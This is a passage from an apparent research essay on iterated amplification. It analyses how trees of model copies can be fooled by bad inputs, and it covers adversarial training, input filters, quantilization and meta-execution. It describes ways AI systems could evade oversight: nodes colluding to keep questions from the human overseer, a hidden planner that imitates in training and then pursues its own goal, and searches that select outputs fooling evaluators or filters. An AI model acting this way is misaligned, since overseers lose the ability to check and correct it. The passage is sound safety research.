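The model will also have bad inputs of its own, because the loss is an average over training questions. Suppose one in a million training questions is of a certain kind, and M gets every one of those wrong. This adds only 0.0001 percentage points to M's error rate, so the designers are unlikely to notice. But a tree working on a new problem might use that kind of question far more often. If one in a thousand subqueries is of that kind, the tree with 1,111,111 nodes will contain about 1,100 failures.

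Amplification trees are likely to produce unfamiliar questions. For example, a node might have to judge how well one fragment of a proof supports a claim that another node has compressed into a private notation. People rarely write anything like that, and a finite training set cannot cover every such case.

More data closes these gaps slowly. Ought trained models on small sets of decomposition problems and confirmed an earlier finding that halving the loss takes k times as much data, where k is a constant that depends on the task. Cutting the loss a thousandfold would then take about k¹⁰ times as much data, or roughly a million times as much if k is 4. Even then, the reduction is in the average loss, and a search inside the tree can concentrate on whatever errors remain.

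### An adversary that chooses the subquestions

Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* would direct human effort toward the model's weak spots (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification). The proposal adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict how well M will answer a question. Training goes roughly like this:

1. A question comes from the training set or from an adversary.
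2. H, or a model of H, either answers it or splits it into two subquestions.
3. The adversary predicts how well M would do on each subquestion.
4. M answers the one it is expected to handle better. The procedure starts again on the other, splitting it further if necessary.
5. H combines the two subanswers into an answer or asks two more subquestions. M trains on the results, and the adversary trains on how large M's errors turned out to be.

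With a little randomness in step 4, the procedure sometimes explores the branch that looks safer. Shah suggested deciding separately whether to examine each subquestion further, so that H could examine both, one or neither, depending on the adversary's confidence.

The adversary would find some errors much faster than random checking. In Christiano's example of the learner that wrongly classifies 1 as prime, a perfect adversary would pick the half containing 1 every time and reach the mistake after about thirteen splits. The adversary would also train M on the strange subqueries that ordinary training data lack, because its questions come from the tree's own decompositions. A real adversary has to learn where M is weak, though, and it may have little to learn from when an error is very rare.

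The proposal would do less about the weaknesses that M copies from H. The adversary predicts the gap between M's answer and the human process's answer. When a sentence causes the same error in both, there is no gap, so the adversary learns to rate the question as safe. The proposal might therefore fix many of the weaknesses that learning adds but leave those copied from H.

Hubinger did not present this as a way to build an aligned system, and he listed several ways it could make matters worse. If either model becomes much stronger than the other, the check may stop working. If both models have goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep certain questions from reaching H. M might also misbehave only on an input that the adversary cannot construct, such as the factors of an enormous number.

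### FAR AI's ratings

FAR AI's 2023 essay compares imitative amplification with other schemes in which a helper model assists in training or checking a main system. It rates each scheme on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper, and on the overall risk.

| Scheme | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
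| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The essay calls these ratings subjective, and they are not based on measurements. In imitative amplification, the helper is a model that has learned to imitate a person, and the main system consists of copies of it. FAR AI rates the incentive low because a helper consulting its own copies has reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. It rates the ability high because the helper may have direct knowledge of its own weaknesses. FAR AI also warns that one adversarial part of the tree could "infect" the rest.

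The low rating for incentive is reasonable if the nodes are trying to help. But a node can avoid a harmful question only if it recognises the question as harmful, and H does not know in advance which arguments would fool H. Proposal search and selective forwarding can also bring bad inputs to the top even when no node has an incentive to exploit another. The rating therefore covers only deliberate attacks, which are not the source of much of the danger in a tree.

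The high rating for ability may be too pessimistic about deliberate attacks, because a node can share a weakness with its copies without knowing what the weakness is. KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, which rewarded it for finding its own mistakes, yet it missed the ones that a separately trained opponent exploited. However, a node that can send test messages to its own copies, like Armstrong's distrustful H, can learn unusually easily what fools them.

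The table has no row for amplification that distils by reward. By FAR AI's reasoning, this scheme would combine the high ability of amplification with the high incentive of reward training. None of the listed schemes scores high on both.

### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation

Christiano thought that even a model trained by imitation would need oversight, because sophisticated reasoning inside it might not be robust. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are far less worried about imitators. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which they don't expect from an advanced imitator.

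Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some process inside the imitator taking control of its behaviour. In one, a planner inside the model imitates people well during training to protect itself, then pursues its own goal after deployment. They reply that such a planner does nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should tend to gradually remove the planner and use its parameters for something more useful. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the model's architecture.

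If they are right, a tree built from good imitators is unlikely to contain nodes that are secretly working against it. That would remove one serious danger, but their claim is about extinction, and a node can spoil a tree's answer without doing anything inhuman. For example, a faithful imitation of H would accept an absurd safety case after reading a reassuring sentence, just as H would.

Their main argument also weakens once amplification begins. After the first round, M learns to match a person with helpers, and eventually an enormous organisation of them, rather than a person alone. The fact that no individual has ever taken control of the world is weaker evidence of what such an organisation would do.

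Search weakens it further, because the selected output may be very unlike a typical one. Suppose only one in a hundred million of an imitator's drafts is something no human would write. Few tests could distinguish that imitator from a person. But selecting the best of a million drafts could raise the chance of such an error to as much as 1%, because the search may favor the rare drafts in which imitation failed.

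One of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals relies on a condition that amplification may remove. David Krueger had argued that an imitator might see people act effectively toward some goal and learn the simpler rule of achieving the goal optimally. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour as a whole doesn't fit that rule, and that nobody could easily assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, since people can't recognise them. A tree that runs proposal searches does assemble a similar dataset, because each answer it passes on for distillation is the one its evaluator rated highest out of many. "Give the answer that the evaluator would rate highest" may then be the simplest description of the training data. A model that learned this rule would seek high ratings, much as a reward-trained model does, even though it was trained only by imitation.

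## Filtering inputs and limiting the search

An imitator still has many of H's weaknesses after training, so designers may also want to control what reaches each node while the tree runs. An input filter blocks or rewrites a text before a node reads it. Limiting the search makes the tree less likely to select a bad text. With either defence, nodes can still read ordinary language.

In an exchange about oversight, Wei Dai asked Hubinger about restricting H to a small, fixed set of inputs. Hubinger doubted that a tree limited this way could compete with other AI systems, and expected to deal with "weird hacky inputs" through "something like filtered-HCH instead".

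### What filtered-HCH checks

Hubinger did not explain how filtered-HCH would stop strange inputs. Christiano defined filtered-HCH in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), the companion post that describes how a tree can check the record of its own work and return an error symbol if it finds a problem. This check happens after the nodes have read and answered their questions, so by Christiano's definition filtered-HCH is not an input filter.

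Filtering still protects some readers, because each subquery goes to another copy of filtered-HCH, so a parent reads only subanswers that have passed a check. In the reactor tree, the warning that all the design files are forgeries would have to pass before the node for design B saw it. But nothing screens the question that a node receives from above, or the documents that a bottom node opens. If the containment chapter contains the sentence about the independent board, the bottom node reads it before the check runs.

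The scheme targets harmful processes that develop inside a very large tree. In his summary, Shah explained that these processes are a concern because selection among messages passing between 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans. He also pointed out that a majority vote works much better for "Is there a problem?" than for open questions, because the answer is yes or no.

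For inputs that make most copies fail, Shah tentatively read Christiano as hoping to exploit the size of the attack. If a malicious computation runs on top of well-meaning humans, only a small part of the whole can be malicious. A small filtered tree might detect that part, and it would have too few nodes to run the malicious computation itself. This could work against a scheme that needs thousands of nodes, but the sentence about the independent board needs only one reader, so even a small tree is exposed to it.

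*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) develops the same idea as a method of analysing the risk of proposals from powerful AI systems. In its main example, a trusted team of advisers recommends turning everyone's skin blue, because blue skin scores higher on the team's measures of welfare than any of its earlier suggestions. A human council finds a plausible explanation for the plan and approves it, and a third of the world's people have blue skin before anyone stops the programme. In the other version, a filter looks for the most useful ways to check whether the plan is a mistake and applies them. It uses health records and literature that the team's scores did not draw on, and the programme stops at the fourth person.

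The example shows why a filter should use information that the evaluator did not. Checking the same welfare scores again would have led to the same approval. But the example assumes that the filter can tell which of its many objections matter, and the post's author admitted that "useful" and "problematic" still needed definitions. A commenter asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be conservative. The author replied that the overseers could follow that advice by building a filter, and accepted that this might take a lot of resources.

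The computation needed for checking could grow quickly with depth. If each of the three checks on an answer takes as much computation as the work it examines, checking quadruples the computation at every level. These increases multiply because the work examined at higher levels already includes the lower checks. The tree with 1,111,111 nodes would need about 15,000 times as much computation as it would without filtering. Distillation would avoid most of this computation, but the trained model would then be predicting the checks' verdicts as well as the answers.

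### Which messages to screen, and who screens them

A filter on incoming text would have to fill the gaps that filtered-HCH leaves. This section reconstructs the choices the filter's designers would face, using illustrative numbers.

Screening the root question and the outside documents would take little compute, and it could catch a sentence that the seller of design B planted. It would miss a sentence that first appears in a subanswer or in one of ten thousand drafts. To catch such sentences, the filter also has to read the messages between nodes.

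At that scale, even a low false-alarm rate is a serious problem. The tree with 1,111,111 nodes passes 2,222,220 messages to answer a single question, so a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand would block about 2,200 of them. If any block stopped the whole run, the tree would finish at least half the time only if the filter wrongly blocked no more than about one message in 3.2 million.

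After a filter blocks a message, the tree must carry on, most naturally by letting the sender reword it. Repeated rewording is in effect a search for a wording the filter misses, even though the sender is not adversarial. If a filter misses 1% of the wordings of a harmful message, and its misses are independent, a sender that tries twenty wordings has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Filters generally miss more attacks once an attacker can adapt to them, and a node that keeps rewording a blocked message adapts in much the same way.

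A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about three years of full-time work to filter the traffic behind a single answer. Hubinger also expected people to leave the process early, once the model had learned to split up questions, so that Amp(M) would become M consulting copies of M. The filter would then probably be M too.

A copy of M that acts as a filter has to read the text it is meant to block. If it reads "further checking would only introduce errors", it may decide that the message needs no checking. The filter has an advantage over the node it protects because it can treat the text as evidence about the sender instead of as advice, and it has to answer only one narrow question. It loses this advantage if the text makes it forget that the text is suspect.

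A simple program that searches for fixed phrases cannot be persuaded, but it misses a phrase that has been reworded, even innocently. A subtree could examine a suspicious message from several angles, but its nodes would send each other further messages that discuss the text and quote parts of it. Those messages would also need screening, so the problem returns at a smaller scale unless the questions inside the filter are much easier to answer safely than the one outside it.

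### Known dangers and unlikely text

Designers also have to give the filter a rule. One option is a list of known dangers, which grows as people find more. Adversarial training could help extend the list. A second model looks for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and the designers add whatever it finds.

Some inputs are easy to describe but very hard to produce. Christiano proposed handling them with what Shah calls pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of situations. The adversary can ask how a model would behave in a world where someone has factored an enormous number, without having to factor it. The rules must exclude descriptions under which no model could behave acceptably, such as "the world in which the agent kills all humans". In the reactor tree, a filter could block the class "messages that discourage the reader from checking a figure" before anyone has found the exact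 wording that works on H.

Shah doubted that adversarial training could give a guarantee, because that would require eliminating every weakness. He had some hope because the training only needs to find cases where a model is deliberately working against people, and these may form a natural, recognisable category. Even if they do, an input filter for a tree is harder to build, because the dangerous inputs include honest summaries and well-meant warnings, which can't be identified by the sender's intentions.

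The other option is to block a text if a human would be very unlikely to write it. This helps against the weaknesses that learning adds, since a model is most likely to fail on text unlike its training data. The filter would block a message built around a twelve-letter nonsense string that happens to derail the model. But it would let through the flattering appeal to a node's expertise, because people often write such things, and the sentence about the independent board, which an honest engineer might easily write.

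A limit on likelihood also leaves too many texts to inspect. For any threshold τ, at most 1/τ different texts can each have a probability of τ or more. If predicting each word of ordinary writing is about as hard as guessing one option out of 64, a typical twenty-word message has a probability of 64⁻²⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁶. A threshold low enough to allow that message could allow up to about 10³⁶ others, which would give a search for adversarial inputs many candidates to try.

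A stricter threshold removes questions that the tree needs. An engineer studying operator error might ask how someone could persuade a night-shift supervisor to ignore an alarm, which is a good safety question but resembles an attack. A node working on a proof may need to read notation that no human has ever used. *Towards formalizing universality* makes the success of amplification depend on whether large teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. A filter that passes only familiar text will block some of that reasoning, most often on the problems for which people wanted a large tree.

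False alarms also make the filter's results hard to use. If one message in a million is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of harmful messages while blocking 0.1% of harmless ones, only about one blocked message in a thousand is harmful. People reviewing the blocked messages will see almost only false alarms and will be tempted to loosen the filter.

### Whether to filter before or after choosing

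In a proposal search, the filter's position matters as much as its accuracy. In the earlier example of ten thousand reactor drafts, ten contain the sentence that stops the evaluator from checking figures, so those ten outscore the rest. Now the tree also has a filter that catches the sentence 90% of the time, with independent misses.

If the filter screens all the drafts before the evaluator scores them, at least one of the ten bad drafts gets through 65% of the time, and that draft wins. If the filter instead checks only the winning draft, and the tree returns an error when that draft fails, a bad draft gets through 10% of the time and the other 90% of runs produce no answer. The tree could avoid these errors by moving down the ranking until a draft passes, but then a bad draft would get through 65% of the time again.

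This is a good argument for the error symbol in filtered-HCH. It also shows why a filter's miss rate on single texts can be misleading. In a search over a million drafts, a thousand would contain the sentence. A filter that misses 1% of those would let about ten through, and the search would select one of them. To reduce the risk of that to 1%, the filter would have to miss no more than one in 100,000 drafts that contain the sentence.

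A real filter's misses are unlikely to be independent. If the filter always overlooks a particular wording, the tree needs only one draft with that wording to get past it. Scoring the drafts that pass the filter therefore favours those that fool both the filter and the evaluator. Distillation can preserve the wordings that passed, because the model learns from the winning drafts.

### Quantilization

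Limiting the search changes how the system selects among options. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better options instead of taking the best. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. That goal leaves out something the system's operators care about, and a strong search for profit may find plans that exploit the omission.

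A quantilizer starts from a distribution D of actions that people trust, such as the designs that competent engineers draft. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks a random draft from the top 1%. With q = 1, it imitates D, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a full search for the highest-scoring action in D's range.

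An action a in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible (ties at the cut-off need a small adjustment). So the quantilizer's distribution Q satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If h(a) is the harm from action a, and h is never negative, then multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

𝔼_Q[h] ≤ 𝔼_D[h]/q.

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system copied the trusted source. This bound holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful or why the evaluator rates them highly.

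If one draft in a million from the trusted source causes a failure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 fails at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. Over a million decisions, that allows up to 100 expected failures, compared with one from plain imitation. The true number may be far lower, because the bound assumes that every harmful draft lies in the top 1%. But drafts that fool the evaluator do lie there, so for internally generated adversarial inputs the failure rate is usually close to the bound.

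Quantilizers compare more favourably with training by reward. In the earlier example, reward training could raise the harmful sentence's share of safety cases from 0.1% to 96%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any action at most 100 times as likely, so it could not raise the share above 10%, however highly the evaluator rated the sentence. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit achieves a higher average score. With normally distributed scores, for instance, sampling from the top 1% does slightly better than taking the best of 100, which has the same limit.

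### How the bound weakens in a tree

The guarantee applies to a single decision, but a tree requires many. If every node in the 1,111,111-node tree chose its output this way, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a single answer could involve about 111 failures.

Some failures need a combination of choices. Suppose two phrases are harmless apart but mislead the root when it reads both, and two separate nodes each produce one of the phrases in one draft in a thousand. Under imitation, the pair appears once in a million runs. If both nodes quantilize with q = 0.01, each phrase can appear in up to 10% of drafts and the pair in up to 1% of runs, so the pair's probability can rise by a factor of 1/q² instead of 1/q.

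Designers can avoid this multiplication by quantilizing the tree as a whole. They would run it many times with ordinary imitation at every node, score the complete runs and choose one at random from the top 1%. Any harmful combination then becomes at most 100 times as likely as under ordinary imitation. However, individual nodes can no longer search, so the method works only if imitation alone sometimes produces a good run.

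If each model that learns to copy the quantilized answers becomes the next trusted distribution, the factors also multiply over rounds of training, as they do for best-of-n selection. Three rounds at q = 0.01 could make a one-in-a-million failure nearly certain. Keeping the original human distribution as the trusted one would preserve the bound, but iterated amplification is meant to produce later models that do things the first one almost never did.

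### What a weaker search gives up

Wei Dai suggested a quantilizer to Hubinger as a way to reduce the pressure on an overseer, but he recognised that the agent would no longer find the very best plans, while a comparable agent trained by reinforcement learning could. He asked how conservative designers would have to be to ensure safety, and how anyone could analyse the trade-off.

The table below applies quantilization to the version of the earlier illustration in which one proposal in a million fools the evaluator and has a true value of −100.

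| Top fraction q | Average true value of ordinary proposals chosen | Chance of choosing a fooling proposal | Average true value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 1 in 100 | 1.8 |
| 0.00001 | 3.2 | 1 in 10 | −7.1 |

Of these settings, q = 0.001 is the best. It gives up much value, since the highest-scoring of a million ordinary proposals would be worth 3.4 on average. This loss matters if a competitor runs the wider search and happens not to encounter a fooling proposal. If such proposals did a hundred times as much damage, the best setting in the table would be q = 0.1.

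Choosing q well thus requires some idea of the failure rate and the damage. If designers will accept B expected failures over N decisions, and the trusted source fails at rate δ, the bound requires q to be at least Nδ/B. For a million decisions, a failure rate of one in a million and one acceptable failure, this gives q = 1, which permits no selection. To use q = 0.01, they would need a source that fails only once in 100 million drafts. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million drafts without a failure. A commenter in one discussion of quantilization raised a related worry, that estimating a system's safety by running it many times means sampling its most dangerous behaviour too. Drafts are safer to sample than actions because nobody has to carry them out, but someone still has to recognise the bad ones, and the drafts at issue are those that people tend to misjudge.

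Another commenter considered the whole idea a failure, because a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can only use strategies shorter than log₂(1/q) bits, which is less than seven bits for q = 0.01. However, this figure measures what selection adds to the starting distribution. Seven bits may be useful when added to the work of good engineers, though they achieve nothing when added to random typing. The defence is therefore most attractive for tasks that people can already do fairly well, and least attractive where a tree needs a huge search to replace creative insight.

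The loss of competitiveness from quantilizing would matter less in Hubinger's scheme, where M learns its answers by imitation and only the oversight uses reward. M's competitiveness would then depend on how capable HCH is and how many resources the oversight requires, and Wei Dai agreed that designers could quantilize the oversight without worrying about competitiveness. The loss remains if reward also trains the answers.

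### Hidden benefits and the experimental record

The simple bound assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He split the true reward into an explicit part U, which the system can see, and a hidden part I. If the trusted actions lose at most k from the hidden part on average, and no action gains more than c from it, a quantilizer satisfies

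𝔼_Q[U + I] ≥ 𝔼_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term matters when good engineers do useful things that the evaluator doesn't score. Suppose half their designs include a spare pump with a hidden value of +10, and the other half use a cheaper layout with a hidden value of −10. The hidden values average zero, so k is zero and copying the engineers loses nothing. But if the evaluator scores the cheaper layout higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only designs without the pump and loses 10 every time.

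If the hidden gains have no upper limit, c is unlimited and the guarantee disappears. Carey proved that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. When losses have a limit but gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, and never from a quantilizer between the two. He also showed that adding an imitation term to the score is not a safe substitute, because a system that picks the single action with the best weighted total can still choose one with an arbitrarily large hidden loss.

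Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In each task, the system received a flawed score. One score rewarded a car in a valley for moving right instead of reaching the finish quickly, another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of hopping, and the third let a pinball player collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked whole demonstrations by the flawed score and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction.

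The systems that optimized the flawed score exploited it and did badly on the true score. The quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score.

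Small samples may explain part of this. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 for the hopping robot, nine for the car and four for pinball, and a model that learns from four games will copy them poorly. Carey noted that the theorems describe exact sampling from the top fraction, while a trained system only approximates it. The experiments support quantilization as a way to avoid the worst results of optimizing a flawed score, but they give much less reason to expect it to improve on the people it imitates.

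### Using both defences

A filter's miss rate is more informative when the search is limited. If the search is unlimited, a filter that misses 1% of bad drafts may offer almost no protection, because the search can find that 1%. Quantilization limits the search so that no draft that passes the filter can become more than 1/q times as likely, however highly the evaluator scores it.

If the trusted source fails once in a million drafts, and a filter misses 1% of its bad drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of its good ones, about one in 95 million of the drafts that pass is bad. Sampling from the top 1% of those by score gives a failure rate of at most about one in 950,000, so the expected number of failures in a million decisions would fall from 100 to about one.

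This calculation requires measuring the filter's miss rate on drafts from the trusted source, including the kinds of draft that mislead people. If H and the filter both accept a persuasive sentence, the people who label the test drafts may accept it too, and the measured rate won't count it as a miss.

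## Keeping the raw input out of sight: meta-execution

A filter has to read the texts it screens, so a sentence that misleads H may mislead the filter too. In October 2016 Christiano proposed meta-execution, which organises the work so that no node reads a suspicious text as a whole. Each node handles most content through pointers, which are labels for text it has not opened.

Pointers also let a tree work on inputs too large for a single node, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains. For example, a tree could not sort a list of a million elements without pointers, because the list is too long to pass to the first node. A pointer lets that node read "Sort {list}" and plan how to divide the work without seeing the elements.

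### How a run works

A message is a piece of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to nodes. For example, "Is {x} larger than {y}?" tells a node what to compare without showing it the numbers. A run begins with a message that asks what the system should do. The node that receives it can take four kinds of action:

1. Open a pointer and read the message behind it.
2. Create a new node and receive a pointer to it.
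3. Send a message to a node and read the reply.
4. Reply to whoever asked, which ends its own work.

Christiano also gave each run a budget, such as a billion operations. Reading or sending a message uses one operation, and a node that asks a question gives part of its budget to the node that answers. A node that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more.

Nothing in a run changes once it exists. When a node answers a question, the system keeps the copy from before the question and adds a new copy with the question in its memory. Christiano chose this design because nodes that could overwrite shared data would need to know how other nodes were using it. The design also helps with security, because an uncorrupted earlier copy is still available if a message corrupts a node, although someone has to notice the corruption first.

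No node has to write out even the final answer. The system asks for the first character, then for the rest, and works out each character's numerical code through yes-or-no questions like "Is the number even?" If it receives any other reply, it asks again.

These rules allow a node to keep opening pointers until it has read everything or used up its budget. It does not see the input only if it leaves the pointers unopened or the designers restrict what it may read.

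### The reactor sentence in pieces

In the reactor tree, H stops checking a figure after reading "An independent board has already reviewed this figure, and further checking would only introduce errors." With meta-execution, the node for design B would see only "How should {message} affect the estimate {e}?" and would ask other nodes what the message means.

Christiano described a way to find a sentence's meaning in an exchange with Wei Dai about translation. A node tries every way of cutting the sentence in two, asks for plausible meanings of both parts, and keeps the most plausible combination. For the reactor sentence, a run might include these steps:

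| What a node reads | What it returns |
|---|---|
| "What does the sentence with list of words {X} mean?" | The most plausible meaning, after asking about its parts {a} and {b} |
| "What could the word {w} mean?" (the node opens {w} and sees "board") | "A committee, or a flat piece of wood" |
| "What does a sentence claim if 'and' joins parts that mean {m} and {n}?" | "Both {m} and {n}" |
| "The author claims that {action} would cause {harm}. What is the evidence?" | "None", after other nodes have searched the design file |
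| "The only argument against {action} has no evidence behind it. Should {action} go ahead?" | "Yes" |

The action is checking the figure, so the check goes ahead, and no node has read the reassuring sentence.

This takes a lot of work. The sentence has 15 words, which gives 120 different phrases of one or more neighbouring words. If nodes never reused an answer, they would ask about these phrases roughly 4.8 million (3¹⁴) times. Christiano expected repeated rounds to make this much care practical, because once a distilled model can handle sentences safely, nodes can give it whole sentences and divide only longer texts.

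The example also assumes that the danger comes from the wording. H may instead be swayed by the idea that experts have already checked the figure, however it is worded. Nodes that search for evidence would then be hard to protect, because they can't easily look for evidence of a claim without knowing what it is.

### What each round should achieve

Meta-execution was Christiano's proposed method of security amplification. The designers start with a component A that answers in, say, a second. They use many copies of it to build a slower system A⁺, which may take a day but whose bad inputs are much harder to find. Then they distil A⁺ into a fast model and repeat.

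The designers do this without finding out what the bad inputs are, because a cleverer attacker would find some that they had missed.

Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose it takes one day to find a bad input for the first component. After twenty rounds, it would take about a million days if each round doubled the difficulty, compared with 21 days if each round added only one day.

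Doubling the difficulty of finding a bad input each round may not be enough for a tree that searches. If every round also trains the model on the best of 100 proposals, the effective search grows up to a hundredfold per round. This matters for Christiano's plan because he wanted security amplification partly so that weak but well-meaning agents could judge the results of very large searches.

The method needs a fairly secure component to start with, one that rarely fails on random inputs. Christiano thought that humans meet this requirement. The method removes only the weaknesses that come from H. Distillation adds new ones, and the model may be unable to represent a fully secure policy. Wei Dai pointed out that breaking a task into subtasks is like programming, so the people doing it will make mistakes, and meta-execution may introduce flaws of its own.

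### Why smaller questions might be safer

Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, explained why dividing questions could make a tree harder to attack. He measured the complexity of a query Q in bits:

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to make up a query at random, would produce Q. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest message that corrupts a node, and k⁰ the complexity below which nodes do not divide questions. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, and nodes can always divide questions more complex than k⁰ into simpler ones, they can keep dividing until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.

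A subquery is not automatically simpler than the question it came from. Christiano assumed that, half the time, the person makes up a query by first thinking of another query and then choosing one of its N subqueries. The probability of a subquery Q′ is then at least

μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum covers every query Qᵢ that could lead to Q′. So Q′ is simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With N = 16, that share is 1/32, which means that the subquery must leave out at least five bits of information about its parent. "If {x} fails, how likely is {y} to fail too?" easily meets this condition, because thousands of engineering problems could lead to it. A subquery that names design B, its cooling system and its review board may not.

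The measure also covers selection inside the tree. For a source that produces queries with probabilities η(Q), Christiano defined complexity as the largest value of log₂(η(Q)/μ(Q)). This is the number of bits of selection needed to get from μ to that source. Best-of-n selection can make a draft at most n times as likely, so a search over a million drafts adds at most 20 bits. An outside attacker who selects equally strongly adds the same amount.

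Christiano was sure this definition was not the right one and expected someone to find a better one. The argument also requires every question below k⁰ to be safe, which depends on how many such questions there are and whether people can test them.

### A phrase that breaks any reader

Christiano tried the idea on three kinds of weakness. In one, a component fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Revealing the letters one at a time would not help, because after "not playing so" the component might guess the rest and fail.

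Meta-execution can split the phrase across nodes. One node reads "the claim that {x} has property {y}", another reads that {y} means lacking property {z}, and each word of the phrase goes to a node that sees only that word. But nodes also write messages, and a node might write the whole phrase in one. Christiano proposed letting nodes vary their behaviour at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which nodes were likely to write the phrase despite the randomness, which seems much harder than sending it directly. The defence works only for unusual phrases. Christiano thought there was probably no way to help a component that fails on a phrase as common as "one more".

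A proposal search can select a run in which the phrase came up by accident. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the phrase, the evaluator exchanges a thousand messages about each draft, and the resulting failure gives the draft an extremely high score. With a million drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a corrupted score and wins.

Random wording makes this problem easy to fix, because a failure in one run will probably not happen again in the next. If the evaluator scores every draft three times with fresh wording and takes the median, the chance of a corrupted score falls to about three in a million. The fix is less effective when the draft itself makes the phrase likely. A safety case that discusses whether night-shift operators play card games would make the phrase more likely in every run, and a search could favour drafts like that.

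### An argument that convinces at every level

People usually learn something from other people's arguments, but Christiano worried that a more capable mind could write one that convinces H of almost anything. Splitting up the words does not solve this, because some part of the tree still has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped nodes could judge it in the abstract, with questions like "Does {x} follow from {a} and {b}?"

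To explain when an argument is *unreasonably* compelling, he imagined someone who knows in advance that they will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X. That person can believe X now. So an evaluation has gone wrong if the person would not think the argument should have persuaded them once they fully understood how it did.

Suppose H reviews an abstract record of the steps and is still convinced by a wrong argument. H may have accepted a single bad step because something inside it was persuasive, in which case another round can divide that step into smaller ones. But the record as a whole may also have misled H. An attacker could then look for an argument that convinces H at first, again when H reviews the record, again when H reviews the record of that review, and so on without end. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point. If one exists,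 extra rounds eventually stop helping, because finding a bad input is never harder than finding the fixed point.

Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He suspected that an argument that survives every review is convincing for reasons H would endorse. Selective evidence may be a counterexample. Suppose a safety case accurately reports forty successful tests but leaves out three failures. Each step follows from the evidence given, and the abstract record looks equally sound. A reviewer will find the fault only by asking what the author omitted.

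A proposal search can produce this kind of argument without a dishonest author. If the drafts mention different tests, the highest-scoring draft will tend to be one that left out the failures. Christiano's standard suggests a defence, because it requires H to consider the source. An evaluator that knows it is reading the highest-scoring of a million drafts can be more suspicious and ask about missing evidence. A node that sees only "Does {x} follow from {a} and {b}?" does not know how the tree chose the argument, so it has no reason to ask.

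### Intuitions that nobody can divide

People can answer some questions within twenty seconds but cannot explain their answers. Most of these answers may be right, but a few could be badly wrong. Christiano gave the example of a person who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and gives an irrational answer. An adversary might arrange for an important decision to depend on such a question.

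Meta-execution cannot look inside the intuition, but it can change how the tree uses it. Nodes can ask many randomly varied versions of the question, compare the answers to similar questions, and reason abstractly about why the answer might be untrustworthy. They can also treat the intuition as one piece of evidence. Christiano was not sure on what grounds one could call something a weakness if it survived all of this.

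In engineering, a reactor failure can show that H's judgment was wrong. Suppose H feels that a system with four backup pumps cannot break down, and forgets that a single flood could disable all four. H would be just as falsely confident about five valves or six generators. A search for the safest design will then favour designs with many backups in the same basement, even though no attacker chose the question.

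Treating the intuition as evidence helps against such a search because it limits the size of the error. If no single intuitive answer can change a risk estimate by more than a factor of ten, one faulty intuition cannot make an absurd design look almost perfectly safe. But a wide search may find a design that benefits from six faulty intuitions, which together could change the estimate by a factor of a million.

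Christiano thought that people could test many of these claims by acting as the nodes themselves. They could check whether they judge arguments at least as well in the abstract as directly, or pick a simple idea and see whether a tree can make decisions without any node encountering that idea, even when the inputs are hostile. Experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project had made him much more optimistic. He still expected it to be hard to tell whether meta-execution makes a system more secure, even if it works in other respects.

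### Safe nodes running an unsafe program

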